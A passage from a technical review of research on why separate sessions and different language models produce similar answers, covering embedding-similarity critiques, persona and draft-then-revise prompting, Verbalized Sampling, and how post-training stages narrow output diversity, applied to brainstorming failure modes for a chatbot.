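*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) reexamines these results. Its first objection is to the comparison that makes a similarity of 0.8 look high. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Any two relevant answers to one question share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so they will score far above 0.11 even if their ideas differ.

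A stricter comparison uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in two ways, using answers that the original team had shared. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.723. For 15 prompts, they used a language model to identify each answer's main idea from its text, and the median was 0.703.

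| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the original study, whatever their ideas | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a model | 54% | 20% |

The original figures in the table come from a sampling method intended to increase variety, and the figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high. The original pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains to be explained. But a similarity above 0.8 is weak evidence that any particular pair is a duplicate. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared a pair that shared an idea with a pair that didn't, the pair sharing an idea had the higher similarity only about 73% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

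The finding about eight models also lacks a good comparison. If each model's answers were unlike the others', the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, those answers would come from about 22 of the 25. Eight is closer to the first case, but nobody has measured what 25 diverse sources would produce.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers containing metaphors for time from 15 models, and used a language model to record everything each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by many rare alternatives. The percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 answers offered several metaphors. In a set of 2,150 answers from the original team, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers are therefore highly concentrated, but they have one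 dominant idea and a long tail rather than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

The effective number depended heavily on whether answers that offered several metaphors were included. It was 6.23 for all the new answers and 1.86 for the 617 that gave a single metaphor. The answers compared time to 37 things, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Asking each instance for a list may therefore help a search for rare ideas by revealing alternatives that single answers leave out.

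In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues describe the two clusters more cautiously, as visually prominent regions of a two-dimensional picture. They now present the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale of the scores, not as a matched baseline.

### When the embeddings spread but the ideas may not

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt makes the answers more varied. They gave the 15 models five alternatives to the plain request for a metaphor, on all twelve topics. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to think of the metaphor most models would produce and choose something else. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the poet prompt, the effective number of directions in which the pooled answers varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

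The number of ideas did not clearly increase. A language model sorted samples of the answers by their main idea, and the effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the plain request, 3.99 for the poet prompt and 3.97 for the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor. The smallest p-value for any change in the number of ideas was 0.39, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. However, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%.

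This result provides little evidence about rare ideas, because the count included only ideas that appeared in at least ten of the 100 answers sampled for each topic and prompt. The share of answers that fitted none of these ideas rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers may contain many new ideas or merely unusual phrasing, and the method can't distinguish between the two. In a hazard search, discarding every failure mode found in fewer than ten answers would remove many of the failure modes the search is meant to find.

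Neither study measured how much people's answers to the same prompts vary. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so the models may be reproducing a common human preference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### What makes a count of failure modes believable

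A believable count needs a written rule for when two entries are the same, fixed before anyone sees the totals. A safety team could sensibly adapt the *NoveltyBench* rule by treating two entries as different if the second would call for another test or safeguard. The people or models who apply the rule shouldn't know which method produced each entry, because their expectations could affect the comparison. Repeating the count with broader and narrower categories then shows whether the conclusion depends on the team's choice of categories.

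The team also needs to check the coding against human judgement, measuring wrong merges and missed matches separately. Wrong merges delete rare failure modes, while missed matches inflate both the list and the estimates of what is still missing. The sample of pairs should include some with low similarity scores, to catch duplicates that are worded differently. Agreement between automatic readers isn't enough. For the time metaphors, once synonyms were matched, a second reader agreed with the first on the main comparison in 100 of 100 answers from one set and 96 of 100 from the other. But both readers were instances of the same model, so they could have made the same mistakes.

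When the count is used to compare methods, each method should supply the same number of entries, because longer lists usually contain more distinct items. The results should show both the total and the number of failure modes that appeared only once. Those rare entries also need a validity check, because an invented or meaningless failure mode is usually unlike anything else on the list and raises every measure of diversity.

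## Experiments on ideas from repeated sessions of one model

Most experiments on intra-model repetition, where separate instances of the same model give similar answers, study ideas for products or research projects. Researchers can collect such ideas from people and models under similar conditions and ask a panel to rate them. Generating these ideas also resembles brainstorming hazards, because neither task has a single right answer.

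### Four thousand research ideas on one topic

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as factuality and coding. They planned to generate far more ideas than they needed and keep the best. They embedded each idea and discarded it if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8, a threshold they chose after inspecting pairs by hand. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic (5%) survived. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the running total of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

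These sessions were not isolated from one another, because each prompt included the titles of all the ideas so far. Each prompt also contained ten papers picked at random from a collection on the topic. The model still repeated ideas, even though each prompt instructed it not to.

Each new idea had to differ from every earlier one, so false matches became more likely as the pool grew. The rule may therefore have removed some ideas that were really new. The 5% figure comes from one model, one prompt and one threshold, and isn't a general limit on what models can produce.

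Although the model's ideas lacked variety, expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated its best ones as more novel than ideas from 49 researchers in the field. But these ratings did not reliably predict how well the ideas would work in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea, and reviewers of the finished projects scored the human ideas higher than the model's on many measures.

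### Product ideas from students and models

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models at inventing a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The human ideas came from 50 business students who took a course in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers picked 200 of these ideas at random and added 200 from OpenAI's GPT-4, half from a plain prompt and half from a prompt that also contained six successful student ideas.

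About 20 college-age online participants per idea said how likely they were to buy the product. The average purchase probability was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's ideas from the plain prompt and 49% for those from the prompt with examples. Of the 40 most popular ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. Another panel rated the model's ideas as slightly less novel than the students'.

The model's ideas were also much more alike than the students'. Pairs of student ideas had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, compared with 0.41 for pairs of GPT-4 ideas from the plain prompt and 0.43 for pairs from the prompt with examples. Because embeddings also reflect wording, the researchers had another model rewrite all 400 ideas in the same neutral style. Between 80% and 90% of the difference remained, so most of it came from content.

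Terwiesch and colleagues then reanalysed data from three earlier studies in which people and models had proposed business ideas for reusing resources, imagined the consequences of unusual events, or listed new uses for everyday objects. The models' ideas were more alike in every comparison. Across all the data, including the students' ideas, average similarity was 0.09 higher for models (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14), but the gap varied greatly. For new uses of objects, average similarity was 0.17 for people and 0.19 for GPT-3. For problems that a resource-saving business could solve, it was 0.25 for people and between 0.45 and 0.64 for GPT-4, depending on the prompt. The researchers restyled only their own 400 ideas, so wording may explain more of the gap in the other studies.

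They also compared newer models and different ways of prompting. The table shows the average distance between ideas for some of the sources they tested.

| Source of the ideas | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four vendors' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, draft first and then revise | 0.698 |
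| GPT-4o, random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, each idea made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

Most of the later models produced more varied ideas than GPT-4, but progress was uneven. GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all scored about 0.75, close to the students' score. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Si and colleagues used scored 0.68. OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out in January 2025, scored only 0.495, and a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organizers.

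The pool of four vendors' models contained 25 ideas from each, and its score was not significantly different from the students'. Two ideas from different vendors must have been about 0.77 apart on average, compared with 0.74 for two ideas from the same model. Pooling improved very little on the best of the four models, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.756 by itself. The main advantage of pooling is that a team doesn't have to know in advance which model's ideas are the most varied.

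The last row of the table matters most to a team that relies on isolated sessions. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o wrote lists of 100 ideas, and the researchers sampled from twenty such lists. When GPT-4o wrote only one idea per session, the average distance fell from 0.679 to 0.452, probably because the model uses up the obvious ideas early in a long list and then has to find others, whereas it starts with the obvious ideas again in every new session.

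Adding random personas or constraints to the prompt made the ideas more diverse when the additions were relevant to the task. The personas were students with different lives, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, and the constraints were requirements such as folding flat to fit in an envelope. Adding a sonnet made little difference. Stranger personas weren't necessarily better. Prompts with varied students led to more diverse ideas than prompts with either near-identical business students or a set of characters that included a Mars colonist and a time traveller. In the reanalysed data on reusing resources, random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons.

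Asking for bolder ideas backfired. After two rounds, many of the products had converged on the same supposedly bold features, particularly scents.

### The first idea and the ones that follow

Deng and colleagues offer an explanation that separates diversity across sessions from diversity within a session. People differ because each knows only a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a programmer start from different knowledge. They call this knowledge partitioning, and argue that a model lacks it because training merges the writing of millions of people into a single probability distribution.

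Within a session, early ideas can narrow later ones. Psychologists call this fixation in people, and something similar can happen in a model because every new word depends on the text before it. If the first product on a list is a smart device that tracks progress, the next few are more likely to track progress too.

To measure the two effects separately, Deng and colleagues collected ideas for fitness products from 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions. Each contributor gave ten ideas, one at a time, with their earlier ideas visible. The people's 990 ideas covered 208 of the 810 possible combinations of industry context, psychological need and product form, while the model's 990 covered 89. Random groups of ten people covered 59.2 combinations on average, compared with 39.5 for groups of ten sessions. The difference is about five standard deviations of the group scores, but this isn't comparable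 with an ordinary effect size because resampled groups vary less than individuals do.

The gap was present from the first idea. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 of the scheme's 28 categories on average, while those of ten sessions covered only 8.7. After that, each further idea added about one category that was new to its own list, for both people and the model. GPT-4o's sessions therefore lacked variety mainly because they started with similar ideas, and they showed no more fixation than people did.

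If the starting points are the problem, different personas should help, whether or not they are creative people. Deng and colleagues tested this with two sets of 99 personas. One set was well-known figures in the fitness business, such as Phil Knight of Nike. The other was a random draw from a public collection of over 200,000 invented people, including a dairy farmer and a hobbyist radio DJ. The famous personas raised GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 164, and the ordinary ones raised it to 208, the same as the human total. Deng and colleagues suggest that famous founders appear together so often in training text that they lead the model to similar ideas.

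Ordinary personas made each list narrower, lowering the rate from 1.02 to 0.88 new categories per idea, because the persona stayed in the prompt and kept steering the session towards the same themes. To counter this, Deng and colleagues used a draft-then-revise prompt. The model first wrote ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then described each product in a sentence. This raised the rate to 1.35 new categories per idea with no persona and to 1.07 with ordinary personas.

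Combining personas with the draft-then-revise procedure gave the most varied ideas. Deng and colleagues compared groups of 83 contributors, the number left in the human draft-then-revise group after they excluded 17 of 100 people for giving answers that were too short or spending too much time away from the task. GPT-4o with personas and revision covered 240 combinations, 22% more than the 196 from people who simply listed ideas. People who drafted and revised covered 184, so the procedure did not help them.

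The ranking held in two newer models, gpt-5.6-sol and gemini-3.1-pro-preview. The table gives how many combinations 99 sessions covered. The corresponding human total is 208.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | gpt-5.6-sol | gemini-3.1-pro-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Draft, then revise | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Famous personas | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas, draft, then revise | 264 | 263 | 274 |

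With the plain prompt, both newer models were less varied than GPT-4o. The first ideas of ten gpt-5.6-sol sessions covered only 4.2 categories on average. The minimum is three, because every idea has one label each for context, need and form, so the ten sessions must have started with almost the same kind of product. A team that uses a plain prompt may therefore get more repetition after upgrading to a more capable model. The advantage of ordinary over famous personas also shrank in gpt-5.6-sol, where the two sets produced equally varied first ideas.

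Revision helped less when GPT-4o had already written out its ten ideas one at a time. The plain total rose only from 85 to 103 combinations across 83 sessions. With ordinary personas, it rose from 190 to 203, and random groups of ten sessions showed no significant gain in combinations. Much of the improvement in the main experiment may therefore come from writing short titles together before developing any of them. Raising the temperature to 1.5 helped even less, adding eight combinations to the plain total for 99 sessions, and at 2.0 the output was often incoherent.

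These totals measure variety, not usefulness. An impractical product in a new combination counts as much as a good one, and the instruction to be bolder may well produce more impractical products.

### Reasoning effort and types of research idea

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports that turning this reasoning on raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a scientific creativity benchmark from about 18 to between 31 and 35. But OpenAI's o3 scored similarly at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

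*On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation Diversity* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) directly examines the variety among more than 300,000 research ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated from keywords at three levels of reasoning effort. Moving from low to high effort increased the average embedding distance between ideas for the same keyword by 13–36%. Model judges' ratings of originality, feasibility and clarity did not detectably change.

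A different prompt, Verbalized Sampling, asks a model for several answers with a probability for each. With this prompt, the model at low effort matched or exceeded the embedding diversity of high effort, and it used 80–100% less reasoning text per idea. Changing the effort and changing the prompt moved the ideas to distinguishable parts of the embedding space, so using both might add more diversity than either does alone. The paper does not establish whether the greater distances reflect scientifically meaningful differences.

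A comparison based on categories of meaning suggests the opposite. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works behind each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. Another model then labelled every human and machine idea with one of seven research motives and one of seven methods. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

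The models strongly favoured ideas that bring existing work together. Connecting separate bodies of work was the motive for 47–64% of their ideas, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23–39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. The models' ideas were also spread less evenly across the seven motives. The effective number of motives, calculated in the same way as for ideas, was between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models and 6.1 for the human papers.

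The prompt may have contributed to this, since it asked models to find gaps across several papers, but the preference persisted with other wordings. Replacing the abstracts with fuller summaries did not help the two models that Chen and colleagues tested. The human comparison is also demanding, because the published ideas came from thousands of research teams and had all passed peer review. It is still a fair comparison for anyone who would replace a varied group of reviewers with one model.

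Reasoning increased the concentration. In Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reasoning raised the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 50% to 71% and cut the effective number of motives from 3.6 to 2.5. In the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the effective number fell from 3.8 to 3.3. This doesn't directly contradict the study of 300,000 ideas, which used other models, another task and another measure. Ideas can cover more topics while following the same pattern, such as joining two existing methods. Similarly, a hazard list could have fifteen entries about fifteen different features that all describe someone stealing data.

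Reasoning also does not replace different source material. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tested four models from 2026 with several ways of choosing papers for the prompt. With reasoning on, ideas from the same set of papers were 17–25% less diverse than ideas generated without papers. Pooling ideas from different sets of papers raised the diversity score by 0.09 on average, a gain that repeated generation from one set did not provide. If the same holds for hazards, giving every session the same incident reports would narrow the lists, and giving each session different reports would broaden the pool.

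### Whether more samples solve the problem

Extra samples cost very little, so a team might keep sampling with the same prompt. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this approach by measuring the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. They call this measure coverage, although it isn't the share of student ideas that the model also had.

As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 model ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and showed no sign of levelling off. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711, so some of the students' ideas remained far from anything the model had produced.

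The steady fall in the average distance to the nearest idea is weaker support for sampling than it appears, because a larger pool can reduce that distance by adding slightly different versions of the same products, without any new concept. This may be why Terwiesch and colleagues saw continuing progress while the number of distinct ideas in the experiment by Si and colleagues levelled off. The two groups also used different models and tasks, and Si and colleagues generated four times as many ideas per topic. If the average kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in ideas, it would still be about 0.34 at 100,000.

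The results from Deng and colleagues give a clearer answer, because they count categories of meaning for both small and large pools.

| Contributors | Combinations in 10 lists | Combinations in 99 lists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 208 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 40 | 89 |
| gpt-5.6-sol, plain prompt | 31 | 68 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview, plain prompt | 29 | 63 |
| gpt-5.6-sol, personas and revision | 68 | 263 |
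| gemini-3.1-pro-preview, personas and revision | 63 | 274 |

Collecting ten times as many plain lists roughly doubled the number of combinations covered, while asking ten times as many people multiplied it by 3.5. For both newer models, ten lists with personas and revision covered as many combinations as 99 plain lists. The advantage of changing the prompt between sessions grows with the number of lists, so a team collecting many lists has even more reason to do it.

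### How far the results apply to failure modes

Product developers need only one excellent idea, so a narrow pool of good ideas may be enough for them. The ideas that GPT-4 missed were also less valuable on average. In the student data, the further a human idea was from the nearest model idea, the less willing people were to buy the product. A safety team can't expect the same pattern, because a failure mode that few people would think of may still be severe.

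The amount of repetition is unlikely to be the same in hazard lists, so neither the 5% survival rate for research ideas nor the ratio of 89 to 208 combinations for fitness products is a reasonable estimate for them. Inventors can propose almost any product, but a system's design and the way people use it limit how it can fail. Twenty reviewers of the companion chatbot should all mention leaked conversations, and their agreement on that point isn't a defect.

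The causes of repetition are more likely to carry over to listing failure modes. Whatever the task, sessions with the same prompt sample from the same distribution, and early items on a list influence later ones. To reduce repetition, the chatbot team could give each session a different ordinary persona, such as a night-shift nurse or a recently widowed teacher, and ask for ten short titles before any descriptions. The model would then replace overlapping titles and explain how each failure on the revised list could happen.

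Asking for bolder answers would be risky when the task is to list failure modes, because a safety team may need hours to rule out a strange one, whereas a developer can reject a silly product idea at a glance.

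## Comparisons of training stages: where the range of answers narrows

Separate sessions of one model tend to start from the same ideas, as seen in the experiments on fitness products. Some developers publish a model's weights from successive stages of training, so researchers can look for the stage at which its answers become alike.

### How preference tuning can concentrate answers

Pre-training fits one probability distribution to text by a huge number of authors. Suppose a model at this stage is asked for one way the companion chatbot could cause harm, and it names leaked conversations 60% of the time, bad advice in a crisis 30% and the closure of the service 10%. Over ten sessions, there is a 65% chance that the model names the closure at least once.

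Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning follows. Raters compare answers, and their choices imply a reward r(y) for each answer y. The developer adjusts the weights to raise the average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best balance between the two is:

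tuned(y) ∝ start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to one. If all three failure modes earn the same reward, their shares stay at 60, 30 and 10%. If leaked conversations earn 0.69β more than the others, their probability doubles relative to the rest. So when β is small, slight preferences among raters have large effects. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

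### The typicality-bias account

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text. They split the reward into an answer's real usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for familiarity, which they measure by the starting model's log probability:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln start(y)

Putting this into the first formula turns the bonus into exp((α/β) ln start(y)), which is start(y) raised to the power α/β. The formula becomes:

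tuned(y) ∝ start(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally useful answers, so it cancels, leaving the starting distribution raised to a power. The power is above 1 whenever raters favour familiar text even slightly, and it is 2 if α equals β. In the chatbot example, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the tuned shares.

| Failure mode | Share before tuning | Share after tuning | Chance in ten sessions, before | Chance in ten sessions, after |
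|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked conversations | 60% | 78% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Bad advice in a crisis | 30% | 20% | 97% | 89% |
| Closure of the service | 10% | 2% | 65% | 20% |

The tuned model needs 48 sessions rather than ten for a 65% chance of naming the closure. With a power of 4, it needs about 1,450. Raising a positive probability to a power never makes it zero, so on this account rare failure modes take more sessions to find after tuning but remain among the model's possible answers.

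To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a pre-trained model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54–62% of pairs.

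This is good evidence that ratings favour typical text, but weaker evidence of how much narrowing the bias causes. Familiar wording may be easier to understand, in which case part of the "bias" is real usefulness. The estimates also use the average log probability per word fragment, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so they don't give the power for any actual model. Replacing human raters with models may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

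### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling follows from this account. If a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any request, it answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke. When it is asked for a range of jokes with probabilities, the most typical reply should be a varied set. In this method, the user requests five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numerical probability. In another version, the user requests only responses with probabilities below 10%.

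In creative writing, the method raised embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

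For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities contributed more for poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The smaller models also lost more quality with the basic version of the prompt.

When the task is to list answers, a plain request for every possible answer may work as well as Verbalized Sampling, or better. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers. It found 92.8% of the correct answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A Llama model with 8 billion weights found 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. Listing failure modes is closer to this task than to writing poems, so the chatbot team should compare the two prompts before choosing one.

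Models seem able to describe more variety than their separate answers contain. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people on a large collection of psychological experiments. In the text experiments, the model's prediction of how people's answers would be distributed had a median divergence of 0.11 from the real distribution. Ten separate answers from the model had a median divergence of 0.29. Some of the difference is due to the small sample of ten answers.

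### Comparisons of versions of the same model

Comparing successive versions of one model is a better test of the effect of tuning than comparing different models, which can't isolate it. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that more strongly aligned models wrote less varied research proposals of similar quality, but those models also differed in size, data and design.

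Zhang and colleagues had models from Tülu 3, an open model family built on Meta's Llama 3.1, continue poems. The base model, which had only been pre-trained, scored 45.4% for diversity. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout.

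Researchers disagree about which training stage narrows the range of answers most. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that DPO reduced the variety of stories much more than supervised fine-tuning did, and that a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards had little effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree. In three open training sequences, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning was the stage that moved models furthest towards the answers that other models give.

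Part of the disagreement may come from how diversity loss is measured. In the Tülu results, supervised fine-tuning removed more percentage points of diversity than DPO, but each stage roughly halved what it started with. The training data matter as well. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three training sequences from the same base model, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers and measured the average embedding distance between them. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage.

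| Training sequence | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | 93% |

The Think model's fine-tuning examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples had more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's sharp early loss of diversity to its narrow data. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, but Instruct did regain some diversity. Switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore any diversity in its answers overall.

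RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but was much less reliable than Think. Its versions solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. By this measure, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. For stories, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though a model used as a judge rated the tuned models' stories higher than the base model's more than 97% of the time.

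A tuned model's shorter merged list of hazards could likewise have lost meaningless entries, real failure modes or both.

### Narrowing without preference tuning

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the narrowing begins in pre-training and that later stages reveal and amplify it. They found that in four Tülu and Olmo models, immediately after supervised fine-tuning, answers to most prompts had an average similarity above 0.7. This result is weak evidence by itself, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that many pairs of answers with different ideas exceed even 0.8.

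Their experiments with metaphors are more informative, because they counted ideas. They fine-tuned a base Llama model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics to teach it the format. The model then favoured particular comparisons for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though none of these comparisons was in the training examples. When they added one example of the most common comparison for each topic, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. Adding one example that called time a sandwich had no such effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when the training data included five to seven copies of that example.

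Base models' answers also converged, without any fine-tuning, when the prompt began like an assistant's reply. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete a plain sentence about time, and the answers varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the sentence, one model gave a river 87% of the time, and the other two gave a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Words typical of an assistant appear to select a narrow part of a base model's distribution. Post-training may narrow answers partly by making the model respond as if such words were always in the context.

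Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turns from the model's in a chat themselves reduced the variety of open-ended answers, even at high temperatures.

These results show that preference tuning isn't the only cause, but they don't establish that pre-training on human text is the source. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pre-training data, which may already contain conversations with assistants. They suggest such conversations as a reason one of their base models, Qwen3, converged with less prompting. The fine-tuning experiments also covered only metaphors and one small model.

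### Training methods that reward variety

Developers can change preference tuning to reward diversity as well as quality. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of answers to each prompt and train the model to prefer a rare, good answer to a common, poor one. Compared with standard training, the method produced 45.6% more diversity in invented personas and 74.6% more in stories, with similar quality.

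Chen, Chakraborty and Wolf (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward a group of answers for both quality and diversity. They measure diversity by the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the answers' embeddings. For two answers with cosine similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so duplicates score zero. Diversity rose substantially on stories, summaries and reasoning tasks without a loss of quality. However, the measure shares the weaknesses of embeddings. The two nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit would score 0.86, higher than the smart kettlebell and jump rope at 0.50. Training on such a score could encourage new wording more than new failure modes.

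*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a method, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability so that common outcomes receive less reward. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores selected layers of a model after post-training. This recovered diversity in three model families and also worked with Verbalized Sampling. Most of these methods require access to the weights, so a team that uses a closed model through a website or API can only change its prompts.

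### Why different developers' models may converge

Models from different companies often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to shared data sources and contamination from synthetic data (model-written text). They did not test these explanations, but other researchers have tested parts of them.

The evidence on shared pre-training data comes from *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026). The researchers gave models 250 short prompts, mostly about facts, and measured how much their 20 most probable next tokens overlapped, after subtracting the overlap expected from unrelated prompts. Models that different projects had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, scored 0.35 to 0.43 with one another, although one had a different kind of architecture. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

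Learning the same correct facts doesn't fully explain the resemblance. Two models trained on the Pile scored 0.25 after less than 1% of their training, when a correct answer was among their top 20 fragments for only 2% of the factual prompts. But these two models had identical training data, whereas commercial developers' datasets overlap by an unknown amount. The comparison also used probable next fragments, which are not the same as ideas for failure modes.

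Shared word frequencies do not fully explain why models favor the same answers. In Parikh's survey of 105 models, the most popular answer was the one used most often in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. If models had chosen answers in proportion to those frequencies, the most popular answer would have averaged a 12% share instead of 63%.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also make models more alike. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling customer-service tasks. They measured similarity in habits such as which optional tools a model uses and how it reuses their results. The Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

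Yang and colleagues also found that Moonshot's Kimi-K2 resembled Claude more than any other outside model they tested. They interpret this as inherited behaviour, but resemblance alone can't show that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, because similar sources or training goals could also produce it.

Synthetic text can spread a habit without anyone intending to copy a particular model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Other developers' models could acquire the same habit if they are trained on those stories, or on text from models trained on them, but this is a conjecture.

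Developers may also reward the same style because their raters, human or automated, prefer familiar text. Under the typicality formula, if two models start with similar distributions and raters favour typical answers from both, each model moves towards its own most common answer, which will often be the same one. Nobody has measured how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from this process and how much from overlapping data or distillation.

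## Studies of shared errors between different models

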